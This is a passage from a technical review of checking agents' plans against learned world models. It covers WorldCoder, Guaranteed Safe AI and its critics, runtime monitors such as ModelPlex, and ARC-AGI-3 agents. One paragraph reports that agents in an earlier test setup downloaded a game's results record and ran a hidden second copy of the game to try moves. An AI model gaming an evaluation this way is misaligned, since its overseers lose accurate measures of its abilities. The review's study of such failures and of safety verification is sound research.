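|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | Two steps straight ahead | Ends the episode on the first step | False, correctly |
| An obstacle | A seven-action detour | Reaches the goal | True, wrongly |
| Correct rule | The same detour | Reaches the goal | False, correctly |

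Wrongly modeling lava as an obstacle does no harm for the goal "stand on the goal square" if the planner looks for the shortest plan. In the model, moving into lava leaves the state unchanged, so a shortest plan never includes that move and the agent stays out of the lava.

Other plans are less safe. Suppose a person or a language model proposes "move forward" followed by the seven-action detour. In the program, the first action does nothing and the rest reach the goal, so the plan passes, but in the game the first action ends the episode. A planner that doesn't have to return the shortest plan, such as Monte Carlo tree search, could return the same sequence.

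The trajectory condition "never stand on lava" is useless as a safeguard here. The final program never puts the agent on a lava cell, so every plan passes the check, including one that leads the agent straight into the lava.

A planner can catch this kind of failure before the agent acts. To test a condition like "never do X", it searches for a plan that does X. For example, if it finds no plan that enters lava right in front of the agent, the program probably can't represent the danger, so the condition offers no protection.

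### Do more accurate models lead to better outcomes?

Schwoebel and colleagues compared planning with different models in the sprint project. At each of 12 steps, a planner tried every sequence of three actions in its model, picked the best sequence and took the first action of that sequence in the real simulation. The final score was features shipped, minus bugs, minus half the debt.

| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
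|---|---|
| Planning with the true rules | 7.5 |
| Planning with a program written by a language model | 7.5 |
| A simple fixed rule, no planning | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Planning with a language model's own predictions | 0.0 |

The first two scores had to match because the language model wrote the program from a full written description of the rules, and the program reproduced those rules exactly. The result shows how much a perfect program helps planning, but not how well a program learned from experience would do.

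The last row suggests that planning with a bad model can be worse than not planning at all, although the comparison isn't quite fair. The language model was so slow that the planner looked only two actions ahead. The planner also assumed that nothing had changed when the code couldn't parse the model's answer, so the score reflects unreadable answers as well as wrong predictions.

A further comparison avoids both problems because it uses models that learned from 10,000 transitions and run quickly. These are the results for four of them and for the exact program, averaged over five runs:

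| Model | Correct predictions in familiar conditions | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 100% | 7.5 |
| Lookup table | 100% | 5.7 |
| Koopman model (linear in transformed variables) | 75% | 5.6 |
| Small neural network | 70% | −2.6 |
| Linear model | 46% | −7.4 |

More accurate models generally scored higher, but the difference in accuracy was a poor predictor of the difference in score. The lookup table was as accurate as the exact program in familiar conditions but scored 1.8 points lower. The Koopman model and the neural network differed by 5 percentage points in accuracy and by more than 8 points in score. When the researchers multiplied the quantities in the state by ten, none of the four learned models made any correct predictions. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the planner leading the agent into states that the model hadn't seen. They developed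 the framework that produces the exact programs, so an independent replication would be useful.

Khan and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Their system, OneLife, learns small rules from a single episode of Crafter-OO. Its model ranked the true next state first only 18.7% of the time, but it correctly predicted which of two plans was better in all three scenarios they tried. Some of these plans took more than 30 steps.

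| Scenario | Better plan: game / model | Worse plan: game / model |
|---|---|---|
| Fight zombies (damage per second) | 2.0 / 2.03 | 1.0 / 1.67 |
| Mine stone (stones collected) | 3.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Make swords (swords made) | 4.0 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |

A model can rank these plans correctly if it has a few central rules right, such as the rule that mining stone requires a pickaxe. The exact positions of cows and zombies matter for predicting the full next state but often not for choosing a plan. But three correct rankings are weak evidence, since coin tosses would get all three right one time in eight.

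For a goal check, the predicted value matters as well as the ranking of the plans. In the zombie scenario, the model overestimated the worse plan's damage per second by two thirds. If the goal condition had been "at least 1.5 damage per second", both plans would have passed the check, but only one would have met the condition when carried out.

The researchers also wrote all six plans themselves, so no planner could exploit the model's errors. OneLife's printed rule for making a stone pickaxe requires wood and stone, but in Crafter the player must also be near a table. None of the plans tested this rule. A planner searching for the quickest way to make a stone pickaxe would leave out the table unless another part of the model required one.

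*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest comparison, covering seven text-based environments that include AlfWorld, BabyAI and a shopping site. At each step, a language model proposed several actions, a world model predicted the text that would follow each one, and the language model chose among them. Bai and colleagues measured accuracy by the word overlap between the predicted and actual texts, from 0 to 1.

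| World model | Word overlap | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | – | 74.4% |
| PatchWorld, rules only | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld, rules and stored texts | 0.69 | 72.9% |
| WorldCoder, adapted to text | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| Word2World, a fine-tuned language model | 0.85 | 63.5% |

The agent completed the fewest tasks when it used the most accurate model. With either that model or the adapted WorldCoder, it scored about ten points lower than with no world model. Bai and colleagues argue that a prediction helps only if it captures the differences between good and bad actions, and that a predicted text can closely match the real one but get the decisive word wrong.

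They also conclude that adding stored texts to PatchWorld made its predictions more accurate and its decisions worse. The gain in accuracy is clear, but the decline in decisions is less certain, because about two thirds of the 3.5-point drop comes from the Maze environment. Every Maze score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that there were very few test episodes, so a single episode may account for most of the drop.

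The experiment also differs considerably from goal checking, because the agent looked only one step ahead and a language model, rather than a fixed condition, judged the predictions. Word overlap is a cruder measure than WorldCoder's requirement that every variable match. Even so, a program could get 99 of 100 variables right in every state and still cause a goal check to give the wrong result, if the one it got wrong was whether the door is locked.

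## Can proofs or several models at once give a stronger guarantee?

A goal check follows one plan from one starting state. If the program is deterministic, a run that reaches the goal proves that the plan will always reach it from that state in the program. A formal proof can cover every starting state in a stated range, every possible plan, or every disturbance of a stated kind, but it is still only about the program. For stronger evidence about the environment, an agent needs a program that allows for everything the environment might do, or several programs to compare.

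### An invariant for the green box

In the small Unlock Pickup level, a locked door separates two rooms of three cells each. Suppose someone wants to be sure that the agent never holds the green box while the door is locked. Running plans one at a time can't establish this, because plans can be arbitrarily long.

The usual tool is an *invariant*, a condition that no action can turn from true to false. If an invariant is true at the start, it stays true after any number of actions.

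"The agent isn't holding the box while the door is locked" is not an invariant. Imagine that the door is locked but the agent is already in the far room, facing the box. The condition is true, and "pick up" makes it false. The agent can't get into that position from the normal start, but nothing in the condition excludes it. A stronger condition does:

```
the door is not locked,
or the agent is in the near room and the box lies in the far room
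```

A computer can prove that this is an invariant by trying every action in every state where it is true. Excluding states in which two things share a cell, 180 of these states have a locked door: the agent has 3 positions and 4 directions, the box has 3 places and the key has 5. Trying all seven actions in each takes 1,260 calls to the transition function. Under correct rules, none of them breaks the condition, because the agent can't walk or reach through a locked door, and unlocking the door satisfies the first line. At most 2,744 states have an unlocked door, and no action in MiniGrid locks it again.

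The proof covers all 180 starting states and plans of any length. It can also expose faults that no plan has used yet. If the program let the agent walk through unopened doors, the computer would find a "move forward" that puts the agent in a locked doorway and breaks the condition.

However, the same method can prove something false about the game. WorldCoder's final MiniGrid program treats lava as an obstacle, so a computer could prove that "the agent is not standing on lava" is an invariant of that program for every plan and every level where the agent doesn't start on lava.

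Listing states works only when there are finitely many. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example with infinitely many, a car with position p, speed v and acceleration a. Slightly rewritten, their formula is:

```
v ≥ 0 and A > 0  →  [ ((a := A or a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})* ]  v ≥ 0
```

The part before the arrow gives the range of starting states. Inside the square brackets, the controller sets the acceleration to A or 0, and the car then moves according to the two equations for any length of time. The star means this can happen any number of times. The whole formula means that the speed is never negative after such a run. The proof is short because the acceleration is never negative, so the speed never falls. But the equations leave out hills, and a real car coasting on a slope can roll backwards.

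Proofs can cover disturbances in a similar way. If "move forward" sometimes fails, the transition function can return a set of possible next states, and the computer tests the invariant in each. The condition about the door still holds, since an agent that stays where it is can't violate it.

### Why Python is harder to verify than a restricted language

The proof about the door runs the transition function without examining its code, so the method works in any language, provided that the function always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input. But the number of states grows quickly (a second key would multiply it by about seven), so for larger worlds a verifier has to analyze the code itself.

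Python makes proofs difficult. A variable can hold a box and later hold `None`. Two names can refer to the same object, so a change made through one also affects the other. A loop can run forever, and no algorithm can decide for every Python program whether it will finish. WorldCoder's printed programs contain the first two problems. The first causes the crash when an agent with empty hands toggles a door, and the second causes the transition function to alter the earlier state.

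A restricted language leaves out the features that cause such trouble. In PRISM, a language for describing systems with chance events, every variable has a fixed range and every rule consists of a condition and an update. A rule for walking through the doorway could look like this:

```
door : [0..2] init 0;                            // locked, closed, open
[forward] x=1 & y=2 & dir=0 & door=2 -> (x'=2);
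```

A *model checker*, a program that tests a condition on every reachable state of a model, can apply such a rule to many states at once. But whoever writes the model has to fix the size of the world in advance and can't use the lists and objects that make WorldCoder's programs short.

Python can sometimes be translated into a language that is easier to verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a project that extracted a Python algorithm for addition from a neural network, rewrote it in the verification language Dafny, and proved it correct for all numbers. The speaker calls it a toy example. Such a proof covers the translated version, and the Python code that the agent runs may still differ from it.

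Property-based testing takes less work than a proof but gives a weaker guarantee. A person writes down a property that should always be true, and a computer searches for inputs that break it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a Python library for this called Hypothesis, explains in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it lets people test code against such properties without writing a full specification. If a level has too many states to enumerate, a tester could check the condition about the door on thousands of random ones, though finding no failure would not prove that the condition always holds.

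### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proofs about world models as a general approach to AI safety. It describes systems with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

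These parts resemble the program, the goal or trajectory condition, and the goal check. But Dalrymple and colleagues demand more of the world model. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects conservatively. In other words, it should allow at least everything that can really happen. If T̂ returns a set of possible next states and T is the true transition function, the requirement is:

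```
T(s, a) is in T̂(s, a)   for every state s and action a
```

If the next states a model allows always include the real one, every real sequence of states is also possible in the model. A condition proved for all of the model's sequences is therefore true of the real one. WorldCoder's program returns only one next state, so it meets this requirement only if it is exactly right. If a conservative program had no information about lava, it would have to include being blocked, crossing safely and losing the episode among the agent's possible outcomes.

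The main argument for the proposal is that testing finds only the failures testers look for. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. A written model also lets regulators and the public inspect and dispute its assumptions. Other safety methods depend on assumptions about the world too, but often leave them unstated.

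One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is at least about 82%.

The arithmetic is sound, but the proof doesn't supply ε. Someone has to estimate it for the steps the planner chooses, not for random ones.

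Dalrymple and colleagues mention programs written by language models as one possible source of world models. They place such programs at level 2, 3 or perhaps 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and name predictive accuracy as a main challenge. Predictive accuracy is also the weak point of an agent like WorldCoder's. Its check of a single plan already establishes whether the plan works in the program, so a better verifier would extend the result to more cases without making the program's predictions more accurate.

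### The critics and their replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

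Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. He replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even with a good model, someone would need detailed measurements of the starting state, and buyers would need to know that their machine is the one the proof describes.

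Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally in his talk that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality closely enough.

One of the proposal's co-authors answers both critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly by arguing that a model has to be sound but needn't be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, showing that a virus can't infect people wouldn't require simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any sequence that might let the virus in. This screening would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the paper concedes that it is beyond current capabilities.

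This answers Dickson on infection, but not on every kind of harm. He mentions that someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a check on how viruses enter cells would miss. But a commenter on his essay objects that some of the proposals, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, are much narrower than he suggests.

The reply also recommends the approach only for areas that people understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. Guarantees over short periods can also be useful. For example, a verifier might show only that a simple backup controller could still take over safely within the next two steps.

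In a comment under the reply, Hatfield-Dodds appears unconvinced, dismissing the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible and asking for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but justify its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

Another dispute concerns effects outside the model. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design systems to be verifiable. A commenter agrees that this could work for a program's own behaviour, but argues that proving the program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet would require a model of that server that includes the bug.

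Dickson's points about complexity and measurement have little force in MiniGrid, where the game reports the full state and a person can write down the rules. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies in full, because the agent has learned its program from a few observations. The co-author's reply cites WorldCoder as evidence that AI can help to build models. WorldCoder is good evidence that a language model can write models quickly, but it is no evidence that those models are sound. Its optimism constraint favours programs in which the agent succeeds, whereas a sound model has to include the ways the agent might fail. The co-author also advises against fully automating the work, and wants human experts to write the models with AI assistance and to be able to audit them.

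### A plan for world models that can be verified

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making verification part of learning. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a specification and a program in a language such as PRISM. A model checker would test the program against the specification and report any violations, and the language model would revise its work. The agent would then act, collect new observations and repeat the process.

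Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has learned to use the main corridor of a warehouse. Its model predicts that a shortcut it has rarely taken is safe and quick, but forklifts use that shortcut. A model checker that checked only the program would approve the route, so he wants the agent to estimate how reliable its model is in each area and to mark poorly explored routes as uncertified.

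The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments. It appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. Delgrange expects that some generated programs will be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors in the specification or the model may grow from one round to the next.

One of the methods he builds on, *safe policy improvement*, keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new way of acting only if it is an improvement in every model. Existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments, but the principle also applies to checking a plan.

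### One program or all of them

Let V be a set of programs that all reproduce the agent's records. WorldCoder and a more cautious agent would use it differently:

```
WorldCoder:      some plan passes in some program in V
cautious agent:  some plan passes in every program in V
```

The cautious agent doesn't know which program is right, so it needs a single plan that works in all of them, rather than a separate plan for each.

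The lava room from the earlier example shows the difference. Suppose it is three cells wide, with the agent on the left, lava in the middle, the goal square on the right and an empty row below. The agent has never seen lava, so its records fit a program that treats lava as floor and another that treats it as an obstacle. The table gives the result of three plans in both programs and under the correct rule, which ends the episode without a reward:

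| Plan | Lava is floor | Lava is an obstacle | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward twice | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Take the seven-action detour | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Move forward once, then take the same seven actions | Pass | Pass | Fail |

WorldCoder could accept the first plan, since it passes in one program. The cautious agent would reject it and could take the detour, which works in the game. Both of the cautious agent's programs are wrong about lava, but their disagreement rules out the direct route.

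The third plan passes in both programs but fails in the game. As before, the first action does nothing if lava is an obstacle. If lava is floor, the agent crosses to the lower row from the middle cell, bumps into the right-hand wall once, and then reaches the goal. The agent takes different paths in the two programs but survives in both. Checking the plan in a third program with the correct rule would reveal the mistake.

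More generally, if V contains the true program, a plan that passes in every program in V also passes in the true one, so it will work, assuming the starting state and goal condition are right. Passing in every program in V doesn't guarantee that the plan will work if the true program isn't among them.

### Paralysis and false confidence

A larger set of candidate programs is more likely to contain the true one, but fewer plans will meet the goal conditions in all of them. If ten yes-or-no questions about the rules are open, a plan may have to meet the conditions in as many as 1,024 programs.

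If V contained every Python program that fits the records, the agent could accept a plan only if it had already taken each step in exactly the same state. For any other plan, V would include a program that fits every record but has a special case making all the objects vanish at the first untried step, so the plan would fail in that program.

A cautious agent therefore has to leave out far-fetched programs, for example by considering only short ones or a limited number of drafts from a language model. Even then, it may never attempt its goal. An agent that has only turned on the spot can't tell whether "move forward" works. If one program in V makes that action useless, no plan for reaching the box passes in every program. WorldCoder's optimistic agent avoids this problem by trying to move and learning from the result.

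One compromise is to give each program a probability and accept a plan if the programs in which it passes have a combined probability of at least, say, 95%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such a distribution over world models. But the agent could still walk into the lava if it gave the "floor" program a probability of 96%.

Testing a given plan in many programs takes little computation, but finding a plan that works in all of them can take a lot, because the planner must track one state for each program. With two programs for the small Unlock Pickup level, there are up to 4,116², or about 17 million, pairs of states.

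The opposite danger is that the programs agree because they share a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent programs that each fail one time in ten would both wrongly pass a plan at most one time in a hundred. If they made all the same mistakes, the rate would still be one in ten.

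Drafts from one language model are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same training and records. Wang and colleagues warn that parts of a system that share data and representations can fail together. If fifty drafts all treat lava as an obstacle, their agreement may show only what that language model tends to assume. Using different language models might help. One could also ask a model to write a plausible program that fits the records but makes the chosen plan fail. Such a program would show which assumption most needs testing.

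### What Fulton and Platzer's method guarantees

Fulton and Platzer developed a method for acting safely when several models might be right. Each of their models contains equations for the environment, a control program, a safety condition, and a proof that the control program keeps the condition true. They derive two tests from each model for the agent to run as it acts. The first checks whether the control program would allow an action in the current state, and the second checks whether an observed transition is consistent with the model.

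At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It discards any model that is inconsistent with the last transition.
2. It finds the actions that all the remaining models allow.
3. It chooses one of these actions using any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The models come from a starting model and a library of changes. A change might add an error term to the equations or turn a fixed obstacle into a moving one. Each change also adjusts the proof to match, so every new model comes with a proof.

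Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if one of the original models is accurate, however wrong the others are. The agent never discards the accurate model, because every real transition is consistent with it. The agent therefore takes only actions that this model permits, and the model's proof ensures that those actions are safe.

They tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. An unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to its controls. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent had no crashes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that used a single model. It also earned more reward. In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road.

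The theorem predicts the absence of crashes, because the researchers made sure that the set included an accurate model. The experiments therefore don't show how to obtain such a set for an environment that nobody has described. The researchers also translated the tests into Python by hand, so the proofs don't directly cover the code used in the experiments, though this gap is small.

This method applies the cautious rule only to safety. The models determine which actions are acceptable, and ordinary reinforcement learning chooses among them. A program-writing agent could do the same by requiring a plan to avoid harm in every program but to reach the goal in at least one. It could then explore by trying plans that only some of its programs predict will succeed.

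But the agent could explore only by taking actions that every program predicts are safe. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent will eventually discard all the wrong models if, in every state and for each wrong model, some action that all the models predict is safe would reveal the error. The lava example doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the agent's set contains all three programs from the table. They differ only in what happens when the agent steps onto lava. The correct program predicts that this step is unsafe, so the agent never takes it and can't find out which program is right.

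The agent can still take the detour. But if a wall blocked the lower row, it would stay on its side of the lava indefinitely, even if the orange cell were harmless floor. A person could get it moving again by telling it what the cell does, or by letting it step there in a copy of the level where losing has no consequences.

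## What does comparing predictions with observations during execution add?

A goal check ends before the agent acts. During execution, the agent can also test the program by predicting the next state before each action and comparing the prediction with what it observes afterward. If they differ, the agent stops, repairs the program, and checks the plan again or looks for a new one.

### Running a plan one step at a time

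The following function carries out a plan in this way:

```
def execute(state, plan, transition, act):
    for i, action in enumerate(plan):
        predicted = transition(deepcopy(state), action)
        observed, signal = act(action)
        history.append((state, action, observed, signal))
        if signal in ("success", "failure"):
            return signal, i
        if not same(predicted, observed):
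            return "mismatch", i
        state = observed
    return "no success", len(plan)
```

The function `act` performs the action in the real environment and returns the new state and any signal that the task has ended. The function `same` determines which differences count as a mismatch.

In the small Unlock Pickup level, the shortest passing plan under the faulty program that lets the agent walk through a locked door is "move forward, pick up". The program predicts that the first action will take the agent to (2, 2), but in the game the agent stays at (1, 2), so `execute` stops after one action. Once the language model has corrected the rule for doors, the old plan no longer passes the goal check, and a new search finds the nine-action plan.

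Comparing predictions with observations keeps the agent from continuing its plan after a wrong prediction, in a situation the plan wasn't made for. WorldCoder usually avoids this problem because it tests the data-fit constraint before every action. The comparison doesn't make the original plan any more likely to work.

The last line of the function covers a different kind of failure, an error in the goal condition. If the plan passed the goal check and every prediction was right, the goal condition is true in the state the agent has reached. If the environment normally signals success but hasn't then done so, the goal condition must be wrong.

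### How a monitor tests whether a proof still applies

Engineers face a similar problem when they prove that a car or robot is safe. The proof is about a model, and *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) points out that it guarantees nothing about a real machine that doesn't fit the model. The paper's method, also called ModelPlex, produces *monitors*, small tests that run while the machine operates and detect when it departs from the model.

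The proved formula, A → [α]P, means that if condition A holds at the start, every run of the model α keeps the safety condition P true. A monitor takes two measured states, one before and one after a step, and tests whether α could have led from the first to the second. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains how this test can be fast enough to use on the road. A theorem prover turns the model into a formula of ordinary arithmetic in advance, so the monitor only has to fill in the measured numbers.

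For the car in Fulton and Platzer's example, which either accelerates at a fixed rate A or coasts, one can work out such a formula by hand. The plus signs mark values after the step:

```
(a⁺ = A  and  v⁺ ≥ v  and  2A(p⁺ − p) = (v⁺)² − v²)
or
(a⁺ = 0  and  v⁺ = v  and  (p⁺ = p  or  (v > 0 and p⁺ > p)))
```

If A is 2 m/s² and the car speeds up from 3 to 5 m/s, it must have travelled exactly 4 metres. If it is coasting, its speed must stay the same. On an uphill slope, a coasting car might slow from 3 to 2.9 m/s, which makes the formula false. The safety condition in that example, that the speed is never negative, still holds at 2.9 m/s. The monitor therefore detects, before the car starts to roll backwards, that the proof no longer applies.

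As long as the formula is true at every step, each measured state is one that the model could have reached, so the proof guarantees that state is safe. But real sensors are never exact, and the slightest measurement error would make the equations above fail. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state is only partly observable.

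ModelPlex monitors also test the controller's decisions, according to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). This allows the use of an unverified controller, because the monitor can step in before the machine acts and reject a decision that the model doesn't allow. A monitor can detect unexpected behaviour in the surroundings only after it has happened. Fulton and Platzer's agent runs both kinds of test.

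The monitor's own code could contain mistakes. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the model down to the program that runs on the machine, and they tried the result on robot hardware. The monitors test the main remaining assumption, that the physical environment behaves as the model describes.

WorldCoder's program allows only one next state for each action, so the equivalent monitor tests whether T̂(s, a) = s′. In ModelPlex, a match together with a proof shows that the machine is still in a region where every action the model allows is safe. WorldCoder has no such proof, so a match shows only that this particular plan has gone as predicted so far.

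### Games that don't state their goals

Three agents from 2026 use the loop in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March of that year. The games come without instructions, so the agent must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. It sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions. Each public game has six to ten levels of increasing difficulty, and the game signals when the agent has completed a level or lost.

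*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a fairly simple agent that writes and tests a Python model of each game. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more control over when to experiment, plan and revise. The third agent, *OPINE-World*, extends WorldCoder.

All three papers report *relative human action efficiency*, or RHAE, which rewards an agent for completing levels in few actions:

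```
level score = min(1.15, (human actions ÷ agent actions)²)
game score  = sum of (level number × level score) over completed levels
              ÷ sum of the level numbers of all levels
```

A game's score also can't exceed the share of levels that the agent completed, with each level weighted by its number. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes the first four in as many actions as the human baseline scores 10/21, or 47.6%. If it needs twice as many actions, it scores a quarter of that. The overall result is the average score over all games.

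| Agent | Language model | RHAE, 25 public games | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov | GPT-5.4 | 41.29% | 8 |
| Rodionov | GPT-5.5 | 58.12% | 15 |
| *OPINE-World* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.40% | 20 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 22 |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 96.7% | 25 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% | 25 |

The table is not a ranking of the designs, because the language models differ and each row comes from one playthrough per game. A later run of Rodionov's agent, which *OPINE-World* uses for comparison, scored 63.74%. In April 2026 the foundation also changed the scoring. It replaced the second-best human with the median human as the reference and raised the limit per level from 1.00 to 1.15. It altered 15 of the 25 games as well.

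None of the three papers tests its own agent on the 55 semi-private games that the foundation keeps for its evaluations or the 55 private ones it keeps for a competition. *OPINE-World* reports raising the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.40%, but Zeng and colleagues list 1.5% as that model's score on the semi-private games, so the comparison may mix two sets. The improvement is large even so, since the models that Zeng and colleagues tested on the public games without tools scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

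Public games also carry a risk of leaks. In an earlier version of Rodionov's test setup, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of results for the game it was playing, and another started a second copy of the game to try moves that didn't count. He blocked these methods and discarded the affected results.

### Two checks before acting and one during

Rodionov's agent writes its own transition rules, goal condition and planner, and checks them with three helper programs. One of these, the *world-model verifier*, replays the recorded actions and tests whether the world model reproduces what the agent observed.

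The *planner verifier* tests whether the planner can find a plan that completes each level the agent has already solved. This resembles WorldCoder's optimism constraint, except that a solved level is known to have a solution, so there is no danger of inventing a false rule to make an impossible goal reachable. If the planner finds no plan, the fault lies in the program, the goal condition or the search. A goal condition that is too lax can still pass, as it can under the optimism constraint.

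The *plan executor* works much like `execute` above. It runs each action in both the program and the game, compares the two resulting pictures, and stops at the first difference. The agent's instructions require it to treat any mismatch as an error and fix it before continuing, but the agent can bypass the executor by sending actions directly to the game.

The executor doesn't compare pictures on the last step of a level. It stops when the game signals that the level is complete or lost, and that signal determines whether the plan has won. Comparing pictures wouldn't work when a level is completed, because the next level appears and the program can't predict a layout that the agent has never seen. Zeng and colleagues therefore check only whether the program predicted that the level would end at that point. *OPINE-World* lets the program store the opening state of each new level but doesn't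 let the reward function read it.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 games but no levels of the game dc22, on which it spent 1,586 actions. With GPT-5.4, it completed four of dc22's six levels. Rodionov suggests that the agent may settle on a wrong model too early and then keep refining it instead of considering alternatives. He proposes, among other remedies, choosing actions that could prove the current model wrong.

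### Goal conditions for experiments

The agent that Zeng and colleagues describe can already do this, because it uses goal conditions for more than winning. It gives the planner a *target predicate*, a true-or-false function of the simulated state, and the planner searches for actions that make it true. The target can be one of three things:

- the completion of the level;
- a waypoint, such as reaching a certain place with enough energy left;
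- a situation in which the agent can test a rule it is unsure of.

In the game LS20, for example, the agent has limited energy and can refill it at yellow stations. An agent that doesn't know whether a station works twice could use "standing next to a station I have already used" as a target. The planner finds a route there, and the agent then takes one more step to see whether the station refills its energy again.

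A passed check means something different depending on whether the target is completion or an experiment. For completion, the agent wants all the program's predictions to be right, including the last one. An experiment needs only the predictions along the route to be right, because the agent is testing the final prediction and a mismatch there is a useful result.

Before relying on a revised program, the agent can replay the entire history of the game, including whether each action completed or lost a level. This matters because a repair can break rules that used to work. In the game AR25, a version of the agent without this replay tried to fix a problem on the third level by changing how its program identified the piece it was moving. Correct predictions on the first level fell from 16 out of 16 to 1.

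### How much does stopping at the first mismatch help?

Zeng and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version on the ten longest games with Claude Opus 4.8:

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No comparison during execution | 52.4% |

Removing the comparison lowered the score the most, by 20.5 points. However, the paper gives only one score per version, and such scores vary. In the main experiment, the complete system averaged 84.8% on the same ten games with the same language model, which differs from its ablation score by about 12 points. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain this difference, because the system used fewer than 1,000 actions on each of these games that it finished in the main experiment. Chance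 may therefore account for a gap of about 12 points. The loss from removing the comparison is clearly larger than that, but the other losses are not.

In one case from LS20, the agent without the comparison assumed that it could reuse the energy stations and committed to a 43-action plan. The assumption proved wrong on the first action, when the agent left a station and it vanished from the screen. The agent carried out the other 42 actions anyway, returned to where the station had been, and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after an observation had failed to match a prediction in the same plan.

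The other two agents provide little comparable evidence. Rodionov reports no ablations. His early tests suggested that simpler versions might do about as well, but those tests used the setup with the leaks. *OPINE-World*'s score fell to 58.16% without the part that tracks which interactions the agent has rarely tried. Both versions compared predictions with observations, so that result is about exploration.

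*OPINE-World* also handles mismatches differently. It drops the plan but can delay the repair for up to five more moves, so that the language model receives several related errors at once. During this time it explores instead of planning towards the goal.

### When the agent has to infer what winning means

WorldCoder starts with an instruction in English. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent's only evidence about the goal is what it sees on the screen and whether the game reports success.

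*OPINE-World* keeps a list of possible goals in English and turns the current favourite into a predicate Ĝ. The inferred reward function then follows directly:

```
R̂(s, a, s′) = 1 if Ĝ(s, a, s′) is true, otherwise 0
```

In the game ft09, for instance, clicking a square changes its colour, and nearby squares show which colour it should have. The inferred condition is that every square has its required colour.

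The replay test requires the reward function to return the recorded reward for every past transition. The planner's test requires it to predict a positive reward for at least one step of a plan. The agent must complete one level before it can use its planner to pursue the goal. Before using a new planner in the game, it also tests the planner's solutions from the starting states of completed levels.

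These precautions can't ensure that the condition is right on the next level. In the game sp80, the agent inferred that it had to fill all the cups. Its plan filled all three, as it had predicted, but the reward was 0. Only the missing reward showed that the inferred condition was wrong. The agent had plenty of moves left, so it ruled out a lack of time and concluded that filling the cups wasn't the win condition. It eventually completed the game.

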